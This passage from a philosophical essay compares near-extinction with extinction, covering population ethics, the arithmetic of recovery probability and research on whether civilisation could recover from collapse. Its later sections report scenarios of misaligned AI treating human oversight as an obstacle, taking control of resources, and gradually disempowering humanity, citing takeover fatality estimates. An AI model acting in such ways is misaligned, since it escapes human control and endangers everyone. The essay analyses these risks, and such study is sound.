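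Most people, however, believe it would be wrong to have a child whose life would be nothing but agony, even if they see no duty to have a happy child. This pair of beliefs, which philosophers call the asymmetry, seems to imply that extinction would be good. Among 500 trillion future people, at least some would have terrible lives. If those lives count against survival and the happy ones count for nothing, the balance must be negative.

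Mogensen argues that this is a mistake, because it assumes a bad thing plus a neutral thing must be bad overall. The numbers below stand for lifetime well-being.

| Outcome | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | never exists |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

B differs from A only by an extra life worth living, so anyone who accepts the asymmetry must say that B is not worse than A. C is better than B because it has the same people, with more total well-being, equally shared. So C is not worse than A. Yet the first person is worse off in C than in A, and the only other change is the addition of the second person, so a supposedly neutral addition has cancelled a loss. The economist and philosopher John Broome calls such neutrality greedy, and regards this as a reason to reject the idea that extra lives are neutral. Those who keep that idea can use the same reasoning to show that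 adding happy and miserable people together need not make things worse, which removes the argument for extinction.

Greedy neutrality can cancel gains as well. Suppose that A contains one person with a well-being of 5, and that adding a second person with a well-being of 1 would raise the first to 6. Giving both people 5 would be better than giving them 6 and 1. But the outcome where both have 5 differs from A only by a neutral addition, so it is not better than A. The outcome with 6 and 1 is worse than that one, so it can't be better than A either, even though the first person gains. Someone who accepts the asymmetry may therefore be unable to say that humanity's survival is better than its extinction, even if they find some other value in survival.

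McMahan rejects the half of the asymmetry that concerns happy people. He argued that if creating a miserable person harms that person, creating a happy one must be a benefit, and that there is normally a moral reason to benefit people. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, a reply to a more recent paper by McMahan, Roberts (2025) agrees that possible people matter morally and that a good life benefits the person who has it. But Roberts objects that McMahan also needs a person's loss to count in an outcome where that person never exists. A miserable child suffers in the world where it is born, whereas a happy child misses out only in a world that does not contain it, and Roberts thinks that such a loss has no moral weight. On this view, parents must treat the children they have well but were never obliged to have them.

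McMahan replies with the example of settling another planet, which would create a great many people with good lives and a much smaller number with lives worse than nothing. If only the bad lives counted, settling it would be wrong, which seems absurd. Roberts answers that each possible settler has an excellent chance of a good life, so settling is permissible, just as parents may accept a small risk for their child in return for a large likely benefit. That is a reasonable account of the choice, but Roberts still ranks the settled planet, with its miserable minority, as a worse outcome than the empty one. Any long human future will have a miserable minority too. On this view, people are permitted to save humanity, but the result may be worse than extinction, which is far from the intuition McMahan wanted to explain.

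McMahan admits that his own view has a problem. If the reason to create happy people is weak, the reason to prevent extinction is weaker than many of us believe, but if it is strong, people have a duty to have children far more often than most would accept. The size of F offers a solution. If a possible happy life has one ten-thousandth of the weight of a present one, it has too little weight to oblige anyone to have a child, but 500 trillion such lives are still enough to make extinction the greater step.

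Roberts would reject this because it implies that enough new lives could make up for harm to an existing person. Someone who mistreats their child does not make amends by having twenty happy children, and Roberts doubts that any larger number would help. The example may be persuasive partly because of the cruelty, which new births would not excuse even if they made the world better. Even so, the disagreement determines the size of the jump, because F is zero for anyone who thinks that no number of new lives can compensate for a death, however good the future would be.

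Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applied this theory to four possible objections to extinction: the people who would never be born, the loss of intelligent life and civilisation, the pain and early deaths of existing people, and the psychological harm to them. She accepted only the last two, because people who never exist can't reject anything and the loss of civilisation is not by itself a complaint that any individual could make. On this view, extinction would wrong no one if everyone freely decided not to have children and nobody suffered as a result.

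Scanlon, a contractualist, compares people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up, although numbers can decide between complaints of equal strength. A war that kills 8.3 billion people gives a hundred times as many people a complaint as one that kills 83 million, but no individual complaint is any stronger.

### Losses that do not depend on the number of future people

Samuel Scheffler argued that extinction would also be a loss for people who already exist. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asked readers to imagine that they would live to a normal age, but that an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after their death. In a second example, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone becomes infertile and nobody dies early. Scheffler thought that many activities would then seem pointless, most obviously long projects such as the search for a cure for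 cancer, but perhaps also art and scholarship. McMahan had made the similar point thirty years earlier that people rely on later generations to finish their projects, preserve their culture and remember them.

This loss of meaning would be largest in a slow extinction through infertility, which would have a casualty count of zero but leave billions of people living with the knowledge that they were the last. It would be very small if a war killed everyone in an afternoon. Losing the meaning of one's work is presumably no worse than losing one's life, so the total loss to existing people could hardly exceed the loss of 8.3 billion lives. McMahan noted that the argument covers only the interests of living people, and added that the development of human culture may be valuable in itself. Scheffler's later work also relies on people's attachment to humanity and to the things they value, which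 they want to last whether or not they benefit.

Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species will be partial ones, which arise from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. Impartial reasons may support survival for a time, but Handfield expects them eventually to favour a quicker end. Our descendants could then face a tragic conflict between loyalty to their own projects and an impartial duty to let humanity end. If this is right, extinction would add a loss beyond the deaths for the people alive at the time, even if an impartial observer might one day see no added loss.

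On Johann Frick's 2017 account, as Mogensen describes it, humanity itself is valuable because of its unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities, and the right response to something valuable is to care about its continued existence. A person who loves a species of bird wants it to survive but need not want as many birds as possible. This would explain McMahan's comparison of the two planets, because humanity survives on one planet just as surely as on two. It also puts the jump exactly at extinction, since humanity survives the 99 percent war but not the 100 percent war.

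Frick's view is harder to use than the total view because it does not specify how large the loss is. Someone could accept it and still think that the deaths of 8.1 billion people would be worse than the end of the species. Mogensen also doubts that the view can be combined with the asymmetry, as Frick hoped, because greedy neutrality could cancel the value of humanity as easily as any other gain. Another of his doubts is whether humanity deserves to be preserved. The philosopher Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust, humanity's end would no longer be a special tragedy, and human activity is also destroying other species that a conservationist would want to keep. A defender of Frick could reply to the doubt about neutrality that people may have a reason to preserve something valuable even if the outcome is not better overall. The doubts about whether humanity deserves to be preserved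 depend on whether great crimes cancel the value of the capacities that made them possible. Few people would apply that reasoning to a single nation, and it is not clear why it should apply to the species.

Parfit's "ideal goods" can also explain a jump in badness at extinction without adding up lives, if the best achievements are still to come. Mogensen questions whether more achievement is always better. Francis Ford Coppola's career might have been greater if he had retired after *Apocalypse Now* in 1979, and the second ascent of a mountain is worth less than the first. If the average standard matters, a long and comfortable decline could make human history worse as a whole, and extinction at the peak would be preferable. But this reasoning seems more plausible for one director than for a species. We don't think less of Bach because mediocre composers came after him, and in medicine or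 the pursuit of justice, later work usually builds on earlier work.

### Views on which extinction is neutral or good

Negative utilitarians hold that only suffering counts. R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that on this view it would be good to kill everyone painlessly, because every person would otherwise suffer at least a little. Mogensen notes that animals would go on suffering, so negative utilitarianism favours the end of all sentient life but not obviously the end of humanity alone. Few philosophers are now negative utilitarians, but many give suffering some extra weight, which can change the sign of F. Suppose that every future life is either good or bad to the same degree, and that bad lives count ten times as much. F is then negative if more than one life in eleven is bad, whereas with equal weights more than half would have to be bad.

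David Benatar opposes procreation on the basis of a comparison between existing and never existing. He argued that the absence of pain is good even if there is nobody to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. He concluded that, since every life contains some pain, coming into existence is always a harm, and it would be better if there were no more people. Benatar does not recommend killing anyone, because people who already exist have an interest in continuing to live. On this view, the deaths in a catastrophe that killed everyone would be terrible, but the absence of people afterwards would be an improvement.

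Mogensen shows that Benatar's position has trouble with ordinary trade-offs within a life. Suppose one life has mild pleasure in two periods, scored 1 and 1, and a second has great pleasure and then slight pain, scored 5 and −1. Benatar accepts that the first life, being painless, is no worse than never existing. The second seems clearly better than the first, so it can't be worse than never existing either. To avoid this result, Benatar would have to deny that a little pain is ever worth accepting for much greater happiness at another time.

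Concern for equality can lead in the same direction. If every pair of people with unequal well-being makes the world worse, more births mean more inequality, and extinction would end it. Gustaf Arrhenius has proposed also counting each equal pair as making the world better. A population with one person at 10 and 999 people at 20 has 999 unequal pairs but 498,501 equal ones.

Harm to animals is the strongest case against human survival because it requires no unusual theory of value. Supporters of the total view who include animals in the sum have to take it seriously. American farms raised nearly 9 billion chickens for meat in 2007, more than the number of people alive today. Many people who have studied these birds believe that their lives are worse than no life at all, and Todd May argued in 2018 that the torment humans inflict on animals is a reason to think human extinction might be desirable.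 But the economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk found that the chickens had enough food and water and that only 5 percent died before slaughter, and concluded that the farms do not cause suffering on a large scale.

Wild animals complicate the calculation. Numbers of land vertebrates have fallen by 28 percent on average in forty years, which is a loss if most of those animals have good lives but may be a good thing if most die young and in pain. In the very long run, human technology might be the only way to protect life on Earth from the brightening Sun. The balance is therefore quite uncertain even for someone who is sure of the total view. The argument from farming also depends partly on practices that people could change without dying out.

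Parfit himself became less certain that survival would be good. In 2011 he asked whether human history, with all its suffering, would turn out to have been worthwhile, and leaned towards yes because our descendants "might, I believe, make the future very good". As Mogensen points out, "might" is much weaker than "will". The past is also irrelevant to the choice between survival and extinction, because neither can change it. In a large international survey, 83.6 percent of people said they were very or quite happy. Benatar thinks people exaggerate their happiness, and a survey of people today can't show how people will live in a million years, or how they will treat other minds. The survey still gives a supporter of the total view some reason to expect that F is positive if only human lives count.

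The table shows what each view adds to the 83 million deaths in the last step. It still assumes that humanity is certain to recover from anything short of extinction.

| View | Size of the jump | Is a death count enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | All of F, for example 500 trillion lives; negative if the future would be bad | No |
| Total view with 5 percent annual discounting | About 1.7 billion lives | No, though it correctly shows the first 99 percent as the greater step |
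| Strict person-affecting view | None | Nearly, if it is combined with injuries and other harms to the living |
| Asymmetry between happy and miserable lives | None, or a gain if bad lives count and good ones cannot offset them | Only if there is no gain |
| Finneron-Burns's contractualism | None beyond the distress of existing people | No, because complaints do not add up |
| Scheffler on our own projects | Large in a slow extinction, very small in a sudden one | Only for sudden extinction |
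| Frick on humanity's value; ideal goods | A separate loss with no agreed size | No |
| Pro-extinction views | A gain that offsets some or all of the deaths | No |

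## How the chance of recovery changes the comparison

Parfit's comparison assumes that the survivors of the 99 percent war would rebuild. Later accounts of the argument, including Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, state this premise explicitly. If recovery is uncertain, the deaths of the first 99 percent already put the future at risk, and only part of the future's value still depends on whether the last 1 percent survive.

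### The arithmetic with uncertain recovery

Let r, the recovery probability, be the chance that the survivors restore humanity's long-term prospects. As before, N is the present population of 8.3 billion, and F is the value of the future in present lives. The 99 percent war kills 0.99N people, and with probability 1 − r the future is lost too, so its expected cost is 0.99N + (1 − r)F. Extinction costs N + F. Going from the war to extinction therefore adds 0.01N + rF, and this last step is the greater one when

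0.01N + rF > 0.99N + (1 − r)F, or (2r − 1)F > 0.98N.

When r is 1, this is the earlier condition that F must exceed 0.98N. As r falls, the required value of the future rises slowly at first, then very fast as r approaches one half.

| Recovery probability (r) | The last step is greater if F exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 billion lives |
| 0.9 | 10.2 billion lives |
| 0.75 | 16.3 billion lives |
| 0.55 | 81 billion lives |
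| 0.51 | 407 billion lives |
| 0.5 or less | No positive value is enough |

At r = 0.5, each step accounts for half of the expected loss of F, but the step from peace to the 99 percent war also accounts for nearly all of the deaths. Below 0.5, that first step accounts for most of the expected loss of F too, so a larger F makes it worse than the second step by an even wider margin.

If we accept Sagan's figure of 500 trillion future lives, the deaths hardly affect the comparison, and the last step is worse than the one before it if recovery is even slightly more likely than not. If recovery is certain, the last step is about 61,000 times as bad. A 1 percent chance that the survivors fail to recover reduces this to 99 times, and a 10 percent chance reduces it to 9 times. The enormous ratios in arguments about extinction therefore depend on near-certainty about recovery as well as on many future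 lives.

A low r weakens the claim that the last increment of deaths matters most, but it also means that people who care about the future have more to worry about. Suppose r is 0.4 and F is 500 trillion. The 99 percent war has an expected loss of 300 trillion future lives, some 36,500 times the number of people it kills, and extinction would add another 200 trillion. Extinction is still the worst outcome, because it removes the 40 percent chance of recovery. But a government that planned only against extinction, because it considered anything less survivable, would ignore the larger part of the danger.

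*Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden 2023) examines whether people who give equal weight to all generations should put preventing extinction first. It compares disasters by dividing the percentage of future lives lost by the percentage of present lives lost. Extinction scores 1 because all present and future lives are lost. A disaster that kills 10 percent of people also scores 1 if every later generation is 10 percent smaller. It scores less if the population partly recovers and more if the damage grows. (Alexandrie accidentally swaps these last two cases in a summary of the published version, but the conclusion follows only if they are in this order.) Preventing extinction therefore saves more future lives for each present death averted only if the population would at least partly recover from smaller disasters.

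On this measure, the 99 percent war scores (1 − r)/0.99, which is below 1 whenever r exceeds 0.01. So even with r at 0.4, where the last step is the smaller one, preventing extinction saves more of the future per present death than preventing the war. The size of the last step and the loss per death are different comparisons, but both depend on the chance of recovery, which a death toll doesn't measure.

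### Whether the survivors would die out

The survivors first have to avoid extinction. In 2020 the researcher Luisa Rodriguez analysed how likely a collapse of civilisation is to cause extinction within about a generation. She defined collapse as almost all of the world's critical systems, such as industrial food production, water, power and government, not working for more than six months.

Rodriguez starts with the minimum viable population, the number of people needed for enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth, which she puts at 100 to 1,000. One percent of humanity today is at least 83,000 times that. A smaller group would not necessarily die out. She mentions that the 10 million Ashkenazi Jews now living descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, and that their population grew rapidly despite higher rates of several genetic diseases.

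She thinks extinction would be exceedingly unlikely after a pandemic that killed 50 percent of people and left buildings and climate unharmed. It would be very unlikely after a nuclear war that killed 90 percent and darkened the sky, and still fairly unlikely after a war with nuclear and biological weapons that killed 99.99 percent and left 800,000 survivors. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 99.999 and 99.9999 percent mortality, when between 80,000 and 8,000 people remain. Parfit's war, which kills 99 percent, is well below that range.

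Much of this optimism comes from the supplies the dead would leave behind. Rodriguez estimates that these could support billions of people for only a few months to a year, but a much smaller population for years, long enough to learn to farm or fish. Between one and two billion people are already subsistence farmers. As a counterexample, she considers European explorers such as the members of the Franklin expedition, who starved in the Arctic while the Inuit around them knew how to hunt there. But a popular survival handbook she checked describes almost all the skills these explorers lacked. Although using these skills is harder than reading about them, survivors would also have knives, lighters and fishing rods.

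The other main reason is dispersal. Suppose 83 million survivors live in 830 groups of 100,000, and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is 0.99^830, or about 1 in 4,200. With far fewer survivors, the chance of extinction depends more on the odds for each group. For 800,000 people in 80 groups of 10,000, Rodriguez calculates a 45 percent chance of extinction if each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out, and about 1 in 5,000 if each has a 90 percent chance.

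Rodriguez's estimates of the chance of extinction depend mostly on the assumption that each group of survivors lives or dies independently of the others. If there were a 5 percent chance of conditions that no group could survive, such as a total failure of crops on every continent, extinction would be at least 5 percent likely however many groups there were. Rodriguez recognises that her figures would be too low if the groups' fates were correlated, but argues that no known disaster affects the whole world equally. She also expects fighting to subside once there is enough food for those still alive. Readers replied that people also fight for revenge, or because they fear that others will attack first, and both motives could be strong after billions of deaths.

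These judgements are careful but preliminary. Rodriguez reports spending less than an hour on one part of the analysis and no more than ten hours on any other, and calls it all a first step. Few people have done more work on the question, and 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* points out that governments have little incentive to plan for a future in which their country probably no longer exists.

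### What past disasters can show

The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans, and about a tenth of humanity. Europe's population had recovered after two centuries, and the plague did little lasting damage to the continent's technology or economy, according to *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a Happier World video based on William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Toby Ord writes in *The Precipice* that civilisation faltered in the affected areas but recovered, so he thinks it would probably survive a global disaster with a similar death rate.

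This evidence comes from losses well below 99 percent. As A Happier World notes, no historical collapse has killed more than 20 percent of the world's population. The only cases above 50 percent were regional, and the rest of the world survived. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics brought by European colonists killed 90 percent of the indigenous population of the Americas. Indigenous peoples survived, but under conquest, so their history can't show how a society would have rebuilt if left alone. Hiroshima had a limited rail service within days of the atomic bomb and regained its population within a decade, but it had help from the rest of Japan. A world that had lost 99 percent of its people would have no outside help.

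ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that more recent evidence makes it unlikely that the eruption of the Toba supervolcano 74,000 years ago nearly wiped out humanity, as scientists once thought. This is reassuring about volcanoes, but it also removes what would have been the best example of humanity recovering from very small numbers.

A longer record, the survival of the genus *Homo*, gives some information about how safe a slow recovery would be. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used it to calculate that the chance of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000 a year. That risk over a 10,000-year recovery would therefore be at most about 1.1 percent. But those early humans already knew how to live without industry. The risk researcher Seth Baum also warns that the estimate leaves out how natural threats might interact with the fragility of modern civilisation.

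### Rebuilding numbers and industry

Recovery, whose probability is r, requires more than survival. If the population settled permanently at 83 million, 99 percent of future lives would be lost, and the result could be an existential catastrophe even though humanity had escaped extinction.

Not all standard population models clearly predict that a population would recover after a disaster. Alexandrie describes three models and considers two kinds of disaster, one of which kills people but spares everything else, as a pandemic might. In a Malthusian model, where resources limit population, the survivors of such a disaster have more land each and can raise more children, so the population grows again. The other two models, in which family size depends on social conditions or on how parents weigh the pros and cons of having children, do not clearly predict this.

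The other kind of disaster destroys people, capital and natural resources in equal proportion. None of the three models predicts recovery in this case, because resources per person stay the same and people have no new reason to have larger families.

That second case fits a permanent loss of farmland better than a nuclear winter, after which the fields become usable again. Families with many children would also make up a growing share of each generation, which is a reason to expect growth eventually. Even so, the models undermine the common assumption that a shrunken population will recover automatically.

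Rebuilding industry is a further obstacle to recovery. Farming began independently in several parts of the world after the last ice age, but the Industrial Revolution happened only once. Small populations can also lose skills they already have. After rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, its people gradually stopped making complex tools, and bone tools had disappeared by about 3,500 years ago. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes such losses to small populations having fewer people to learn from and fewer who can improve on what they learn.

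MacAskill is nevertheless optimistic about recovery. Eighty million survivors would be about as many people as lived in 2500 BC, but they would have machines to take apart, libraries to read, and probably some engineers and organic chemists among them. They could skip centuries of invention by starting with, for example, a working generator and a book about electricity.

The main exception is fuel. The first industrial societies relied on easily accessible coal, much of which people have already burned. MacAskill calculates that the coal left near the surface in 2010 held about 7,800 exajoules, slightly more energy than the world got from all fossil fuels between 1800 and 1980. That is enough for now, but the supply is shrinking and unevenly spread. His quick estimate is a 95 percent chance of recovery with accessible coal and 90 percent without it.

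If we take those figures as values of r, losing the coal raises the break-even value of the future from 9.0 to 10.2 billion lives, which will change few people's minds about Parfit's comparison. It has a larger effect on the ratio. With 500 trillion future lives at stake, the last step goes from 19 times as bad as the step before it to 9 times.

### Regaining prospects as well as technology

Technological recovery is easier to define than the recovery of everything that mattered. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* notes that "recovery" has no standard definition, and proposes that a civilisation has recovered once its technology is just short of what it would need to destroy itself again. By that definition, a recovered civilisation still has the most dangerous part of its history ahead of it.

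A recovered civilisation might also have more reason to expect disaster than the present one does. MacAskill gives the example of someone who is 90 percent confident that a civilisation at our level has a 1 percent chance of collapsing in the next century, and thinks there is a 10 percent probability that the chance is 40 percent. The overall chance of collapse is then 4.9 percent. If a collapse happens, the probability that the 40 percent estimate is correct rises from 10 to 82 percent, and the chance of a second collapse, once civilisation has returned to the same level, is about 33 percent. MacAskill says that more realistic starting beliefs would shift less. The estimated risk would still rise after a collapse, so r should be lower than the chance of regaining modern technology.

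Haydn Belfield, who wrote a book chapter on collapse and recovery, thinks extinction after a collapse and unrecoverable collapse are both unlikely, but does not rule out either. In a comment on the video by A Happier World, Belfield argues that the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, since they could be much worse than today's. A civilisation could rebuild its industry under permanent misrule, and that outcome should not count as success in estimates of r.

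Overall, the evidence makes it reasonable to put r above one half for a 99 percent disaster that leaves the survivors usable land. If r is 0.6, Parfit's ranking holds for anyone who values the future at more than about 41 billion lives. If r is 0.51, that threshold is ten times as high. The evidence falls far short of showing that r is 0.99 or more.

### Equal deaths, different prospects

Disasters that kill 99 percent of people can have different values of r, because the conditions survivors face depend on how everyone else died. For example, 8.217 billion people could die in a fast pandemic that spares isolated groups and leaves infrastructure standing, or in a nuclear war followed by years of crop failure.

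Survivors of the pandemic inherit the victims' food, along with farmland, power stations and libraries that served a hundred times as many people, and they can plant crops the next season. A reader of Rodriguez's analysis similarly argued that after her 50 percent pandemic, survivors could run only the best half of the farms and power plants and still have more food and energy per person than before. Another reader replied that workers might stay home for fear of infection, and that industry could stop even though nothing was broken.

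Most victims of the war's famine, by contrast, die because the food has run out. Rodriguez cites models in which a war between the United States and Russia cools the Northern Hemisphere by 10 to 30 degrees Celsius and the Southern by 5 to 10 degrees. For a rough calculation, she assumes that such a war destroys 55 percent of supplies, and she expects the cooling to last one to ten years. Many survivors would end up in the few regions where crops still grew, perhaps in Australia and New Zealand. Being less dispersed would make them more vulnerable, since a single drought or another attack could reach a large share of them.

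Suppose, for illustration, that r is 0.9 after the pandemic and 0.6 after the war. If F is 500 trillion, the expected loss of future lives is 50 trillion for the pandemic and 200 trillion for the war. The war is about four times as bad, although the death tolls are identical.

A casualty count can even rank two disasters in the wrong order. If the war killed only 90 percent of people, it would cause 747 million fewer deaths than the pandemic. But with 500 trillion future lives at stake, the war would be worse if the chance of recovery were lower after it than after the pandemic by more than about 1 in 670,000. For someone who valued the future at only 10 billion lives to judge the war worse, the difference would have to be about 7.5 percentage points, which is still smaller than the gap in the example. On a strict person-affecting view, the count would rank the two disasters correctly, or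 nearly so.

Pandemics do not always leave a better chance of recovery. Isolated groups might know how to fish and farm but include nobody who could restart a power station, and survivors elsewhere might avoid one another for years if the disease persisted. Someone could also design a pathogen to spread more widely than natural ones do. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, researchers who studied engineered diseases thought one was extremely unlikely to be the main cause of human extinction, whereas Ord's estimate for the coming century is as high as 1 in 30. To estimate r, a forecaster would need to know who was spared and why, which a death toll does not show.

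### Survivors with an enemy

Unlike a drought or a virus, a hostile agent might look for the people it missed. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make anthrax weapons, wanted to kill everyone except its several thousand members. Had it somehow succeeded, the number of survivors would have been around or below the level at which Rodriguez thinks extinction is more likely than not. One person who replied to her analysis expects most of the extinction risk from war to lie in a future with far larger arsenals, including billions of drones that hunt down survivors, even in bunkers.

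Misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that conflict with human ones, could combine the aims of such a group with much greater ability. It would not have to hate anyone. In one scenario that ÓhÉigeartaigh describes, a highly capable system treats human oversight as an obstacle and then changes the Earth's environment on a large scale without regard for whether people survive. Many research leaders consider such outcomes highly unlikely. But if one occurred, the calculation with 830 independent groups would no longer apply, because the same system would threaten all of them for as long as it kept running. Even if it killed no more people, it could prevent the survivors from rebuilding by keeping the land and energy they needed.

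Not every disaster involving AI would have this feature. If people used AI to design a pathogen and the outbreak ended on its own, the survivors would have much the same prospects as survivors of any other pandemic with the same pattern of deaths. If an uncontrolled system caused the same number of deaths and remained active, r might be close to zero. Evidence from plagues and famines would then be a poor guide, because in all of those cases the cause of death eventually went away.

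If r is 0.01 and F is 500 trillion, the deaths of the first 99 percent of people would bring an expected loss of 495 trillion future lives, and the deaths of the last 1 percent would bring only 5 trillion. Most of the loss might come even earlier, possibly before anyone had died, because if nobody could stop the system once it escaped human control, the future would depend on its goals from then on.

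## Existential catastrophes with few or no deaths

An event could destroy most of the value of humanity's future without killing anyone. Recovery then depends on whether billions of people can regain something they have lost, such as their freedom or their ability to have children.

### Lock-in, lost capacity and sterility

Greaves imagines a dictatorship that takes over the world and makes life grim for the vast majority. People organise a resistance and hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes, but the regime's AI technology has made it permanent. Only the dictators' inner circle knows this, so everyone else may rationally go on hoping for as long as humanity exists. Intuitively, the existential catastrophe happens when the regime takes power. If people later found out that they could never remove it, they would be learning of a catastrophe that had already happened.

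Greaves also describes a dictatorship that people have about a 1 percent chance of overthrowing. If humanity's potential meant the best future still possible, this regime would not have reduced it, because a free and flourishing world could still come about. Greaves concludes that potential must mean something else, because the takeover would be an existential catastrophe despite the small chance of escape.

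A rough calculation suggests that a regime could destroy most of the future's value even if it seized power without killing anyone. Suppose that lives under the regime are worth a tenth as much as they would otherwise have been, that 500 trillion future lives are at stake, and that the chance of an early overthrow is 1 percent. The expected loss is then 0.99 × 0.9 × 500 trillion, equivalent to about 446 trillion lives. The chance of overthrow would have to exceed 44 percent for the expected loss to fall below half of the future's value.

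Real dictatorships usually kill people, so the death count would rarely be zero. But the number they kill depends on how brutal they are and how much resistance they meet, and is a weak predictor of how long they will last.

A lasting fall in the number of people the Earth can support could also happen without early deaths. If people live for 100 years and births drop from 83 million to 8.3 million a year, the population shrinks from 8.3 billion to 830 million within a century, even though everyone dies at a normal age. If the population never grows again, 90 percent of future lives are lost. In Greaves's example the cause is extreme climate change, which would surely kill many people too. But even 4 billion deaths would be less than a hundred-thousandth of a loss of 450 trillion lives.

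If everyone became sterile, births would stop, but people would at first die at the usual rate. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that losing the ability to reproduce is not yet extinction, and that predicting extinction from it requires explicit biological and technological assumptions. The most important assumption is about whether doctors could find a cure. They would have perhaps fifty years before the youngest women were too old to carry a pregnancy, or longer if artificial wombs worked. Decades later, people might start to die early because too few people of working age remained to grow food and care for the old, and by then a cure would probably come too late.

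The table compares these cases with the 99 percent war. The probabilities are invented.

| Event | People killed | Expected loss, out of 500 trillion future lives |
|---|---|---|
| War that kills 99 percent, with a 90 percent chance of recovery | 8.2 billion | 50 trillion |
| World dictatorship with a 1 percent chance of overthrow | 0 | 446 trillion |
| Permanent nine-tenths fall in carrying capacity | 0 | 450 trillion |
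| Universal sterility with a 10 percent chance of a cure | 0 | 450 trillion |

Someone with a strict person-affecting view would reject the last column but would still have reason to distrust the death count for the dictatorship, which makes life miserable for billions of people who already exist. Greaves expects that even people who don't think extinction would be enormously bad will probably regard a technologically enabled totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe.

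### A sudden AI takeover

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes between decisive and accumulative catastrophes. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event in which a superintelligent system, far more capable than any human, ends humanity or causes its irreversible decline. More computing power is useful for almost any large goal, and a system that has more of it becomes better at obtaining factories, energy and money. Each gain makes the system harder for people to stop, so it could take control before anyone had died.

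In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI systems took over, about half of the people now alive would die in expectation, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25 percent. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, but they are useful for working out when the deaths would occur. Some people might die in failed takeover attempts, or because killing them made a successful one easier. Others might die later, as AI-run industry spread across the planet and perhaps boiled the oceans or took the biosphere apart for materials.

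Greenblatt thinks extinction is less likely than survival, partly because keeping people alive would probably delay the industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources that the systems could eventually reach. Even a very weak motive to spare humanity might therefore be enough. The expected death toll is still more than 4 billion, but the actual toll could be anything from almost no one to everyone, even though humanity would have lost control in each case.

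In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, with little in between. Levin argues that people would fight back, so an industrial expansion could kill them as a side effect only if they had lost all power almost instantly. If Levin is right, many successful takeovers would involve an enormous death toll, and casualty counts would identify them better than Greenblatt's estimates suggest. But a government that waited for deaths before intervening might already have lost the ability to intervene, whether the killing began during the takeover or years afterwards.

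### A slow loss of influence

In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms from AI weaken society until a further shock causes a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. AI-made disinformation has ruined public debate, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs. Society could survive any one of these. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents, markets crash, riots break out, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

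Some deaths might come early in this scenario, because private laboratories are also using AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Most would probably come with the blackouts and wars, after years of damage that had barely affected the casualty count. To the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ruining humanity's prospects for good, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. Interconnection is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but it is only weak evidence that the collapse would last. The world economy recovered from COVID-19, and the reasons for optimism about rebuilding after other disasters apply here too, unless the AI systems that caused the damage keep causing it.

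Humanity could be disempowered gradually, without a collapse. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that even incremental improvements in AI could undermine human influence over the economy, culture and the state. People steer these systems explicitly by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because the systems depend on their work, taxes and cooperation, and that influence shrinks as AI does more of the work.

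Companies replace employees with cheaper AI, and people lose their wages and then their part in business decisions. A government that no longer depends on its citizens' labour has less reason to look after them. AI systems also produce more and more of what people read and watch. In the past, a culture that made its members unproductive tended to die out, but this check disappears once nobody needs people to be productive. Losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep in the others, since citizens without money or reliable information struggle to influence the state.

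Later work adds detail to parts of this process. *Memetic Capture* (2026) puts culture first, because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. In its account, distorted values lead to bad politics, which leads to bad economic regulation and faster adoption of AI, which distorts culture further. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a political system in which elections continue and representatives approve what algorithms recommend, but the real power lies with the algorithms.

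An earlier stage might be visible in ordinary work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment patterns in real chatbot use, suggests that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems acting alone. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values while humans still do part of it.

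People could lose their influence to AI without anyone dying as a result. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence while their living standards hold up, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer meet their basic needs. Deaths caused by the loss of influence would begin in the absolute stage. Before then, AI-designed medicines might even lower the death rate. Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, regards the two dangers as basically one issue and expects them to happen together in likely scenarios. If so, employment figures might provide a warning years before mortality figures did, though high unemployment would also be consistent with much better outcomes.

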